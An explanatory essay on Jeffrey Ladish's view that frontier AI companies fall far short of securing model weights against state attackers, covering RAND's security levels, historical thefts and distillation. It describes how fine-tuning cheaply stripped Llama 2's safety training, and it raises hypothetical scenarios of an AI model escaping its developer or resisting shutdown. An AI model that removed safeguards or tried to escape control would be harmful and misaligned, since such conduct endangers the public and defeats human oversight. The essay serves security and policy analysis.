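# Jeffrey Ladish on protecting frontier AI model weights from theft by states

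## Who is Jeffrey Ladish, and what security scale does the argument use?

Jeffrey Ladish, executive director of the nonprofit Palisade Research, argues that AI companies cannot yet stop a determined top intelligence service from stealing their most capable models. Ladish thinks most of the engineering needed to prevent such a theft already exists, but that companies will not pay for enough of it on their own. The fullest statement of the argument is a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024).

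The companies in question are frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the most capable level of the day. A thief would want a model's weights. A language model is a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers on enormous amounts of text until the model gets good at predicting what comes next, and the final numbers are the weights. They are stored in a file, and anyone who can read the whole file can copy it without removing the original.

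Training a frontier model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), the American research organisation whose security scale Ladish borrows, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, about four to every three words). Besides the weights, a thief needs chips to run them on and the model's architecture, the layout of the network, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. In an interview with Filan (2024), *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Ladish contrasted stolen weights, which work straight away, with stolen weapons designs. Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter and learned a good deal from them, but they could not build the aircraft from the plans alone, because so much of the manufacturing knowledge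 is not written down.

Leaked weights are also impossible to take back. When Meta let researchers request the weights of its first LLaMA model in early 2023, someone put them on a public file-sharing network within a couple of weeks, without having to hack anything. The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat, since a frontier model runs to terabytes and a company can watch for or physically block an unusual transfer of that size. The training code (the source code and methods used to build a model) is far smaller, so Ladish thinks it is harder to protect.

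### What a state has that a criminal lacks

A ransomware gang wants money, so it picks easy targets and announces itself once it has succeeded. Top state attackers are the most capable national hacking services, such as those of China, Russia, Israel or the United States. They can target one company for years without the company ever finding out.

Part of the difference comes from zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Ladish told Filan that one for the Chrome browser might cost a million dollars, and that each use risks discovery, after which Google fixes the flaw and the attacker loses the investment. So even states have to ration them. RAND cautions against reading too much into such prices, because a state that already has a stock of flaws and the means to exploit them pays much less for one more attack than the price suggests. States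 can also get zero-days in ways that nobody else can. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's work on the subject, says in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024) that Chinese regulations require any researcher or company with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its own hackers.

Attackers can also get in through a supplier, without the target making any mistake beyond trusting an update. Nevo's example was the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers hid a backdoor in the software updates that SolarWinds sent to its customers, and 18,000 organisations installed it. The hackers chose about 200 of these to exploit, including Microsoft and the US Treasury, and ran each of those intrusions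 manually. They had access for roughly 14 months before anyone caught them.

States can also bribe an employee, threaten an employee's family, or send a spy to apply for a job. Nevo gives an example in which 50 people can read the weights and the chief executive is 98 percent sure that each one will stay honest. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, which leaves almost two chances in three of a leak. The 98 percent is hypothetical, but the calculation shows why so much of the advice in this field is about giving fewer people access to the weights.

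### From corporate security to Palisade

Ladish came from corporate security, starting as a security engineer at Concur Technologies, then running security for the cryptocurrency company Reserve, and then a consultancy. Ladish also spent a couple of years on nuclear and biological risks, including policy work at Stanford. According to a biography for a Singapore AI conference, SCAI's *Jeffrey Ladish* (2025), Ladish did the work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, through the consultancy, Gordian, and has since advised the White House and the Defense Department.

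The credential people usually mention is Ladish's job at Anthropic. In early 2022 the company's security team consisted of Ladish and Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, both part-time. Ladish left the same year and went on to start Palisade, which tests how well AI systems can hack, deceive and manipulate, and shows the results to policymakers and the public. By the time of the 2024 talk, Anthropic's security team had grown to a few dozen people under Jason Clinton, who came from Google. Ladish's inside knowledge therefore comes from a very small operation and stops in 2022. Ladish explained in a note attached to the published talk that the remarks about Anthropic reflect an outsider's understanding as of February 2024.

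Ladish also acknowledged to Filan, "I've never been a state actor." People who defend against ransomware quickly find out whether their defences held, but those who defend against an intelligence service may see no sign of an attack, and then cannot tell whether nobody tried or somebody succeeded.

In 2022, two years before the talk and while he was still at Anthropic, Ladish wrote *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* with Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance and computing hardware. They argued that state hackers would increasingly target organisations trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in every area. They gave three reasons. Near-term AI might bring military advantages, for instance in drones, submarine detection or hacking tools. The leading laboratories held intellectual property worth stealing for commercial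 gain. And the argument that AGI could decide the balance of power was available in published books, which military leaders could read.

They wrote that a state would send hackers if its government believed AI was strategically important, even wrongly, and would not if it failed to notice a real advantage. They acknowledged that spies might ignore AGI laboratories if AGI seemed too remote, but expected the laboratories to make products that states cared about well before AGI arrived. They also expected attacks on suppliers and AI policy researchers.

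Ladish and Heim then described how much a company has to defend. The paper describing GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the model. The Linux kernel, one of a great many components, has over 20 million lines of code. They called protecting such a project from criminals "difficult but not extraordinarily difficult" and protecting it from a state extremely difficult. Their post included no way to measure where a given company stood between those two levels.

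### RAND's two reports

RAND supplied the security scale. Its interim report, by Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny, came out in 2023 and ran to about ten pages. The full version, *Securing AI Model Weights*, followed at the end of May 2024. It added Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley as authors and moved Matheny to the acknowledgements.

The main source is interviews with 32 experts (the conclusion gives the number as 31). Six were government security specialists, six came from the wider security industry, fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, four were independent AI experts who had worked at such organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. From these interviews and published cases, the authors compiled 38 attack vectors (distinct ways of getting closer to the weights) in nine categories, ranging from password guessing to military takeover.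 They included a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real uses that were not public.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each able to do whatever the weaker ones can. The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with only basic protection. They rated eight of the 38 vectors as probably infeasible for the lower three classes and feasible for one or both of the top two. A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against those eight.

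The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five attacker classes. The table gives the resources that RAND assigns to a single operation in each class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting AI know-how, reprints them unchanged.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | People and time | Budget, up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
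| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber powers (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

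For OC5, the strongest class, money arguably matters less than its other advantages. RAND credits it with expertise years ahead of anything public, infrastructure and access built up over decades, and the legal cover and communications interception that only a state can provide.

RAND lists the measures it would expect to see at each level. SL1 means using modern products carefully, with multifactor login, reasonably prompt updates, and sensitive data kept inside the company. SL2 means applying standard good practice everywhere and keeping the weights on servers and off laptops. The SL2 measures are not meant to address insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

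SL3 is the first level that addresses threats from insiders. Staff can reach the weights only through software built to make copying hard, the company reduces the number of people with access, and two independent layers of defence protect the file. SL4 no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Purpose-built hardware limits how fast data can leave, and the chips use confidential computing, which protects data even while it is being processed. SL4 also requires four independent layers of defence instead of two.

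SL5 requires eight layers of security and protection equivalent to US government requirements for Top Secret material. The weights must also stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when they are serving customers. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". Some of the equipment did not exist, and RAND thought a company would probably need help from the national security agencies.

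The distinction between SL4 and SL5 matters most for Ladish's argument, and it does not depend on which country is attacking. The top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The same Chinese service could therefore be an OC4 attacker for one company and an OC5 attacker for another, depending on how badly it wants what each company has. Ladish told the audience that SL4 might be enough if you are number 400 on China's list.

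The scale is fairly solid at the lower levels. RAND found that experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but disagreed more with each step up. At SL4 and SL5, the levels Ladish's argument is about, the disagreement was fundamental. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The definitions of these top levels are clear enough, since they only name an attacker, but the experts disagreed about whether a given list of measures would keep that attacker out. RAND presents its lists as a starting point, not a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which takes its name and goal from RAND's top level, has since drafted requirements for AI data centres.

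### What Ladish had read, and when

Ladish gave the talk in February 2024 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, and Filan published the interview on 30 April. Both drew on the ten-page interim report, because the full report came out at least a month later. Ladish posted the written version of the talk on 19 July 2024, after the full report was out, but it is still the February talk with light editing and some added notes. A more recent interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food* (24 May 2026), is mainly about AI systems that resist shutdown or copy themselves between servers.

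Ladish told the audience that conversations with Nevo and Lahav had shaped the talk a lot, but that the opinions in it were not theirs. So although the levels are RAND's, the judgement that companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3 in early 2024 is Ladish's.

Ladish's spoken summaries of the levels also differ from RAND's final wording in two places. Ladish describes SL3 as protection against most non-state attackers, such as ransomware gangs, but leaves out the disgruntled employee, whom RAND puts in the same class, so a company could meet Ladish's description without meeting RAND's. Ladish's description of SL5 is stricter than RAND's. Ladish told Filan that a company at SL5 can defend against the top states even when they make the attack a priority, while RAND asks only for a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such attacks.

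## How far short of stopping a top state attacker are AI companies?

In the February 2024 talk, Ladish put most AI companies between SL2 and SL3 and said they need to be at SL5. At that level, a typical company could keep out most opportunistic criminals but could not count on keeping out a well-organised gang, although Ladish thought companies varied quite a bit on this. It was not secure against even a moderately resourced state operation. Ladish wants SL5 because top state attackers choose which targets to concentrate on, and it seems realistic to expect them to choose the leading AI companies.

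Ladish called the rating an "informed guess" and told Filan that it came from talking to people. The rating uses RAND's scale, but RAND did not assign it. In the same interview, Ladish said, "I think they'll get to SL3 this year." He had just moved from discussing AI companies in general to discussing Anthropic, so "they" may mean Anthropic alone.

Ladish could not name an organisation that clearly meets SL5, but guessed that some defence companies and intelligence agencies are at SL4 and a few perhaps at SL5. A year later, in an early 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*, Ladish said that even most parts of the US military and government fall short of SL5. Ladish is therefore asking AI companies for better security than most of the US military has, but adds that the companies are not lazy and are trying.

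Filan asked how much of the gap a company could close by adopting practices that already exist. Ladish first offered "a pretty wild guess" of 20 percent. He then said that an ordinary company's security staff might close 20 percent of the gap and the best people at Google perhaps 70 percent, which leaves 30 percent for new research. These percentages are too rough to rely on, but they show that Ladish thinks people at a few very large technology companies already have most of the missing knowledge.

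### Four thefts

The talk backs up the rating with four break-ins, and each makes a different point about how defences fail.

Ladish began with the F-35 fighter. Ladish said the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone, so it had strong reason to protect it. But many companies worked on the aircraft, and Chinese hackers broke into the less secure ones, then used that access to get into others. Ladish showed the audience a picture of the Chinese fighter that the stolen plans had helped to build. This makes the plans look more immediately useful than they did in the Filan interview, where Ladish stressed how much they left out. However useful the plans were, the hackers got them by starting with less secure suppliers.

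The next victim was the Office of Personnel Management, which holds the US government's staff records. Applicants for a security clearance fill in a form about their debts, romantic history and foreign contacts, so that the government can judge whether somebody might have leverage over them. Chinese state hackers took about 22 million records, along with a large number of fingerprints. The theft could also expose CIA officers, even though the CIA kept its own records in a different database. Some officers work abroad under cover as diplomats, and real diplomats were in the stolen files, so an American diplomat who should have had a clearance but was missing from the files was probably a spy. Ladish says the US had to pull officers out of posts around the world. For an AI company, the files themselves may be more worrying, because they contain much of what someone would need to blackmail the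 people in them.

The third case concerns NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells phone-hacking software to governments. Attackers usually have to get the victim to click on a link, but NSO's attack on the iPhone needed only a phone number. The phone received a PDF disguised as a GIF image. The file exploited a flaw in the code that processed it, built a small virtual processor out of simple logical operations on pixels, and ran the attacker's program on it. The message then vanished, and the attacker could use the phone as a remote microphone and camera. (Ladish mistakenly told Filan that the file built a JavaScript compiler, but he describes it correctly in the talk.) Employees can't prevent this attack by being careful, and the buyer doesn't need great hacking skill. Ladish suggested Mexico and Saudi Arabia as possible customers. An attacker who controls an employee's phone still has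 a lot of work to do before reaching the weights in a data centre.

The last case is Lapsus$, a hacking group that Ladish described as only slightly older and more serious than a bunch of teenagers. In 2022 its members tricked their way into Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, and moved through its internal network. They stole source code, information about graphics cards, and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. They also hacked Microsoft and Okta, which handles logins for other companies. The group used no zero-days or advanced tools.

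The Lapsus$ case is the most relevant of the four to the rating, because SL3 is supposed to stop groups like Lapsus$. If Nvidia and Microsoft could not stop it, a much younger AI company plausibly could not either. The other three cases show that states can beat well-funded, highly motivated defenders. But none of the four thefts was of model weights, and Ladish picked them because they succeeded. To put a number on the risk, we would also need to know how many similar attempts failed.

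### Complexity and the price of a break-in

Ladish asked the audience to raise a hand if they had found malware on a computer in the past year, and very few did. Ladish thinks half the room would have done so in 2000, and credits Microsoft, Google and Apple with the change. In May 2026, Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that automatic updates are the main reason most people are not hacked.

This has not stopped top state attackers. They have spent heavily to keep up, and the systems they attack have more parts than before. An AI company has developers' laptops with email, browsers and shared documents. It also has servers that collect training data, servers that train and test models, a code repository, a website, and an interface through which customers send requests. All of these depend on software libraries that other people write on computers the company does not control. A company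 can isolate some of these parts from one another, but Ladish thinks that is hard to do well. He also thinks that every program, apart from a handful of very simple ones, contains exploitable flaws.

Ladish told Filan that a small team could probably build a device that let two people exchange messages safe from states. It would send only encrypted text, with no PDFs or emojis, and outside experts would audit it and try to break in. It would also be no fun to use. An AI company faces the same trade-off between security and usability on a much larger scale, and it cannot train a frontier model on systems that simple. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, likewise argued that SL5 requires a radical cut in complexity. She listed as an open question whether a company could still serve customers at that level.

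Ladish says top states could break into almost any target but don't hack everyone, because zero-days are so expensive that they have to choose. In the May 2026 interview, the host, Nathan Labenz, said he had assumed for ten years that everything was hacked. "Assuming you're hacked is a bad practice," Ladish replied, because people who believe it stop working out what they most need to protect. He said the Chinese government could get into Labenz's accounts if it wanted to, but it might have to spend $100,000, and it has other people to spend that on.

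Rationing protects people whom nobody much wants to hack, such as a podcast host, but it is much less reassuring for an AI company. The $1 billion that RAND allows for a single top-priority operation would pay for 10,000 such break-ins at $100,000 each.

AI is also making zero-days cheaper to find. In May 2025 Thiergart reported that someone had just used o3, an OpenAI model, to find one in the Linux kernel. A year later Ladish said that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, was very good at finding such flaws and could do it with some autonomy. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws, so it is not obvious which side gains. In early 2025 Ladish expected attackers to have the upper hand for about a year, and the contest to become more even over the following two or three years. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to find every flaw and fix it without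 breaking anything. As an example of what can go wrong, Ladish cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of computers at once and grounded flights for days. By May 2026 Ladish was saying only that the balance would shift in ways that are hard to predict.

### What a clean record proves

When Filan brought up the security of AI companies, Ladish had written down only one phrase, "security epistemology", by which they meant the problem of finding out how secure you are. An engineer who runs servers can measure how often they were up, but seeing no sign of state hackers is only weak evidence that a company is secure. Ladish remembered adding one protection after another at Anthropic and wondering whether any of it was working.

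Malware that gains the highest level of permission on a computer can see everything the user does and switch off the security software that would report it. A forensic lab might still find traces. A factory reset will almost always remove malware from a phone, but the owner never learns whether there was any.

Ladish also has some evidence that undetected break-ins are common. Former insiders have leaked lists of the US National Security Agency's targets, and Ladish finds that most of these targets had not disclosed a break-in. Ladish concludes that many victims did not know they had been hacked. This seems likely, but the comparison does not quite establish it. A company that discovers a foreign intelligence service in its network may have good reasons to keep quiet, and some of the listed targets may never have been hacked.

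Ladish said in the talk that state actors will be able to steal "model weights and crucial intellectual property", and added, "In fact, I expect it has already happened." At least one public case comes close to this for intellectual property. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. In the talk, Ladish cited no case of a state stealing weights. Ladish told Filan that it would be very useful if someone could go through everything Chinese hackers had tried against OpenAI, "but obviously I don't get to do that".

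The lack of a public case barely counts against the claim. Suppose the public would hear about one in ten such thefts, and you start out thinking it equally likely that a state has stolen weights and that none has. After hearing nothing, you should lower your estimate of the chance of theft from 50 percent to about 47. The one-in-ten figure is made up, but any low figure gives much the same result. Your conclusion stays close to your starting belief, and Ladish's starting belief depends on the SL2 to SL3 rating, which was a guess.

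Another possible test is whether a copy turns up. The Washington Times (2024) spoke to Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that had interviewed people at leading AI companies in coordination with the State Department. In a third-hand account, one insider told them of a security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the company's own had appeared in China. The Harrises found this reasoning baffling, since a spy agency would be unlikely to put a stolen model on a public leaderboard.

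I would not dismiss the official entirely, and Ladish's own remarks suggest why.

Ladish told Filan that someone in China or Russia who stole GPT-4's weights could quickly launch a successful competitor, and guessed that outsiders could recognise the weights even after further training. The absence of such a product is therefore some evidence against a theft for commercial gain, but not against a theft by an intelligence service that keeps the weights to itself.

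Resemblance between models has also become harder to interpret. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of American ones, which could make the models similar without anyone stealing the weights. Companies that work this hard to collect answers probably do not have the weights, although their government might.

Better evidence would have to come from inside an AI company or an attacking state. A leaked list of Chinese targets could confirm Ladish's claim. Evidence against it would require a company to have good records of what left its data centre. If the only outgoing cable physically cannot carry more than one megabit per second, a terabyte takes about three months to get out, which is long enough that somebody should notice. The company would also have to check what people carry out, because all of o3's weights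 would fit on a hard drive in someone's pocket, as Ladish pointed out in early 2025. Outsiders have no such records, so for them Ladish's claim is a reasonable suspicion that they cannot test.

### What Ladish says about China

China is the state Ladish mentions most. Two of the four cases in the talk are Chinese operations, and a researcher working for Ladish compiled a two-page list of targets that Chinese state hackers are publicly known to have compromised in 2023. When asked how many military targets these hackers get into, Ladish said, "I don't know." If an AI researcher had recently travelled in China, Ladish would send their phone to a forensic laboratory, a precaution most people do not need.

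In the early 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Ladish said American officials ought to worry about a hypothetical future case in which an AI model wants to escape from its company, works out which employee is a Chinese spy, and makes a deal. In May 2026 Ladish described a different hypothetical, in which one country's models become so much better at hacking that the other country cannot tell whether it has lost control of its own computers, and both governments become paranoid.

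Andrew Lohn (2026), testifying to a US commission on relations with China, was similarly cautious about what has happened, but said that China "may want to steal" weights, training methods or chips, both to help its own industry and to undercut American markets and influence. Lohn also thinks China is in a different race from the American companies, which are trying to build the most capable systems regardless of cost. This matters for how much security is enough, because Ladish's case for SL5 assumes that a top intelligence service will make frontier weights a priority. If Chinese leaders care less about having the best model, more of their attempts may be the ordinary kind that SL4 should stop.

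### The rating since 2024

In early 2025 Ladish again rated AI companies between SL2 and SL3. Some might have reached SL3, Ladish said, "but it's not obvious to me", so Ladish could not say whether the SL3 forecast from a year earlier had come true for Anthropic or any other company. Ladish added that most people in the field would agree with this assessment.

Thiergart roughly agrees. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. In May 2025 she gave her own estimate that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She noted that nobody states these levels publicly.

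Even that may be generous at the lower end. Thiergart said in the same talk that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops, a practice RAND expects a company to have ended by SL2. A year earlier, the Harrises had told The Washington Times about staff who took work laptops to a nearby Starbucks and ran experiments on models without proper supervision. The Harrises would not name the companies. Google DeepMind said it takes security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment.

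The Google case also suggests that AI companies fall short. Thiergart said that the engineer took more than 500 documents about chip design. Ladish considers Google significantly ahead of most companies in defending against states, and many others in the field also look up to it. Yet the thief was a single employee, and RAND expects a company to deal with insiders at SL3. Google may well have guarded its weights better than these documents, since far fewer people need to handle weights.

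Ladish and Thiergart work in a small field and may have been talking to the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. This hardly matters for SL5, because Thiergart's most favourable estimate was that the best companies had begun on SL4, and she said the industry was not on track even to have the option of SL5.

In May 2026, Ladish discussed how to stop a model from escaping during a test. A company could put the computer that holds the weights, and the one running the test, on a network with no physical connection to the internet, which is the isolation RAND asks for at SL5. Ladish said some companies might already do this in some cases, but in general they don't yet, "because it's annoying and expensive".

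## What does Ladish think would follow from a theft?

A state that stole a frontier model could start using it straight away, unlike the hackers who took the F-35 plans. Filan suggested credit card details as a closer comparison, because a thief can use them at once. But stolen weights don't soon stop working the way stolen cards do.

In the talk, Ladish first cited a recent statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI systems might be two to three years from being able to help with biological weapons. He also raised AI's capacity for hacking, deception and scientific research that could lead to weapons nobody has thought of yet. He did not think the models of February 2024 were capable enough for a theft to be catastrophic, but he expected that to change within a few years.

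AI has improved fastest at hacking. A state that stole a model like Claude Mythos could use it to find its own zero-days, and Anthropic would have no way to see this happening.

### Safeguards that a thief can remove

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Ladish argues that this training does nothing to stop someone who holds the weights. His evidence is Palisade's 2023 work on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

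Ladish was supervising two junior researchers, Simon Lermen and Pranav Gade, who had started on an earlier and smaller model. A few weeks later Meta released Llama 2. Mark Zuckerberg had said that safety would be a priority, and Ladish thought Meta's team had done "a pretty decent job" of it. The researchers removed the safeguards from a version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) for a few hundred dollars, and doing the same to the 70-billion version cost no more. Both versions still followed instructions, but they also answered requests about topics such as hacking, harassment and violence.

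Filan counted at least three papers with much the same result in October 2023. Ladish said some of the others had found it even easier than his team did, and he expected the cost to keep falling.

Ladish guesses that safety training is easy to remove because it only teaches the model when to hold back, and leaves intact what the model learned from the internet about producing harmful answers. Filan found this odd, since a habit that shallow ought to be as easy to teach as to remove. Ladish replied that the habit may be shallow "over a pretty large surface area", so that a company has to cover every kind of request while an attacker only has to undo the general tendency. He admitted that he did not really understand the mechanism.

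The experiment showed that safeguards can be removed cheaply, but it did not show that removing them leads to much harm. Ladish said Llama 2 was "just not that smart", and he agreed with Filan that the fair comparison is with what someone could already find through a search engine. No one had to steal Llama 2 either, because Meta had published its weights. The same weakness affects every model whose weights are published.

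Ladish extended the point to safeguards that protect the developer. If a company had a very powerful model with controls that kept it from acting against the company's wishes, those controls would probably make the model slower or less useful. A thief trying to catch up could remove them and immediately get a more powerful system. Ladish called this "a very specific story" and doubted that anyone could make such a model safe by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in the first place. He was more confident of the general point that whoever has the weights can change them.

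### Would a thief be less careful?

Most plans for handling very advanced AI rely on the developer being cautious. OpenAI, for example, planned to build systems about as capable as people and have them research how to make AI safe. But the same systems could research how to make AI more powerful. Ladish asked the audience to imagine that somebody under a lot of pressure stole them, and to consider whether the thief would carry out OpenAI's safety plan or race ahead and scale the model up. He thinks there is "quite a bit of a selection effect", because an actor who would steal a model is unlikely to be careful.

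Ladish's argument only works if some states are more willing to steal than others. If every top intelligence service would steal a frontier model given the chance, a theft is not evidence that the thief is reckless. A weaker argument is easier to defend. The country with the best model has the least reason to steal one, so the thief is probably behind and therefore has a reason to hurry.

A state might also want to keep some of the safeguards, because although its weapons designers need a model that will discuss weapons, its leaders want one that obeys them. In May 2026 Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that neither the United States nor China wants AI to undermine human control, and he hoped they could make a deal on that basis. He also said American companies are pressing ahead because each expects the others to. So a state that steals a model may be more careful with it than Ladish's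 argument suggests, and the company that developed it may be less careful.

Ladish's argument doesn't depend on the thief being more reckless than the developer. Suppose they are equally careful, and each has a 10 percent chance of making a disastrous mistake with the model. If the chances are independent, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one of them makes such a mistake, so the theft has nearly doubled the risk. The numbers are invented, but almost any others would also show an increase in risk. The developer may also become less careful, because it is hard to justify holding back a model that a rival already has.

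What a thief can do with a stolen model depends on how many chips it has. Running the model or removing its safeguards takes far fewer chips than training a stronger one. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese company DeepSeek, said that training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, and that DeepSeek could get only 16,000 of them. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

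A government could gather more chips than a single company. Huawei expected to make 750,000 chips in the year, so Beijing could give one project 200,000 by diverting a little over a quarter of them from other buyers. Chinese companies also have other sources of chips. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a senior US official who said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and describes other companies using data centres in Southeast Asia. A shortage of chips would probably slow a Chinese thief down without stopping it.

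The thief also needs engineers. In 2024 Ladish pointed out that OpenAI's competitors had taken a long time to match GPT-4. He thought they had enough chips but were held up by the engineering. China now has plenty of capable AI engineers, though, and Liang complained about a shortage of chips.

### Why training code may matter more

Ladish told Filan that the training code is "probably even more important" than the weights. He most fears somebody building a still more powerful system before anyone knows how to make it safe. A cautious developer might have an extremely capable model and deliberately wait to build the next one. A thief with only the weights gets the existing model, but a thief who also has the code can build the next one.

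Code is also harder to protect than weights. Filan pointed out that many employees have to read and edit it, and Ladish agreed that far fewer need access to the weights. The smaller size of code matters even more than the number of people with access.

The illustrative cable carries at most 1 megabit per second, so a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to copy out. If the code comes to 100 megabytes, it would take about 13 minutes. To make copying the code take 93 days as well, the company would have to limit the cable to 100 bits per second, or about a dozen characters per second.

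Ladish got the idea of capping uploads through the cable from Ryan Greenblatt, who set it out in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. A cap could work even if an attacker had taken over every server behind the cable. But a company cannot set it below the amount of data it has to send its customers, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues explain in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. One megabit per second is only about 11 gigabytes a day, probably too little for a large AI company. At 100 gigabytes a day, a figure they use to explain the idea, an attacker could steal the weights in ten days and the code in under a minute and a half. Compressing the text sent to customers would allow a lower cap. Anthropic has already adopted upload limits, according to Rinberg, but a cap that delays the theft of weights by weeks would barely delay the theft of code.

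Filan noted, on the other side, that a thief with only the code still has to do the training. The weights already contain the result of that computing. So which theft is worse depends on what the thief lacks. Going by Liang's figures, a Chinese company might gain more from the weights. Ladish's ranking fits a thief that has plenty of chips and engineers and lacks only the methods, which describes a US competitor better than it describes China.

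### What would a state gain?

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee doubts some of the motives usually given for stealing weights. Banerjee dictated the post in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, but it usefully distinguishes between the possible gains.

Ladish thought that whoever stole GPT-4 could quickly launch a successful competitor. Banerjee, by contrast, does not expect a state to make money by selling access to a stolen model. Russia, for instance, has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices, and the victim could respond by releasing something better. Banerjee also thinks the weights would teach a thief little about how to build models, beyond the architecture, but that attackers who got that far have probably taken many of the company's research secrets too. Other governments might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but not if a free model is only a couple of months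 behind. One reader correctly replied that some of these were reasons not to steal weights, and added that a thief might also work out some of the training data.

Banerjee sees more value in misuse, and in stealing a model that the company has not released. If OpenAI were using a future model internally that made its AI research five times as fast, a country that stole the model could speed up its own research similarly and might overtake the United States. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* similarly argues that such a theft could let Chinese developers get around American chip controls and benefit from billions of dollars of American research. They would still need enough chips to run many copies of the model, so the gain might be well short of fivefold.

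Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, is a cheaper way than theft to get much of what a released model can do, and it requires no break-in. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have collected billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it saves them a lot of time and money. Just Security reports that Anthropic found three of the six had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

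One possible reason for China to risk stealing model weights, even though distillation works so well, is that distilled copies are worse than the originals. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that foreign copiers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Kratsios has an interest in saying so, and Just Security notes that outsiders cannot easily measure how much a company gains from distillation. But Just Security also puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, so distillation has evidently not closed the gap.

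A developer can also defend against distillation. The agencies advise companies to look for suspicious accounts and subtly change the answers those accounts get. A company can't do either once a thief is running the weights on the thief's own chips. Outsiders also can't distil a model that only the developer's staff can use, which is the kind Banerjee thinks is most worth stealing.

Open-weight models raise a similar doubt. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Lawfare reported that one independent index ranked it second in the world and another ranked it third. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was still behind the best proprietary models, but planned to publish its weights within days. Anyone who can download a model that good and remove its safeguards has much less to gain from stealing one that is already on sale. This weakens Ladish's point about misuse, at least for models that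 the public can already use.

However, the agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. If American companies cut off that supply, the free models may fall further behind, which would make stealing weights more attractive again.

Ladish does not think a theft would ruin the company. If OpenAI lost its weights, he told Filan, "they would still survive and they'd still be a very successful company", because it would keep its engineers and train the next model. Filan added that if North Korea stole GPT-4, OpenAI might not lose any revenue, since North Koreans would not have been paying customers. Most of the harm would fall on other people, so a company has less reason to pay to prevent it.

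## What does Ladish want done, and would it work?

Ladish said in the 2024 talk that protecting model weights is one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because it needs no new fundamental science. By contrast, Ladish told Filan that nobody even knows whether alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend, is tractable.

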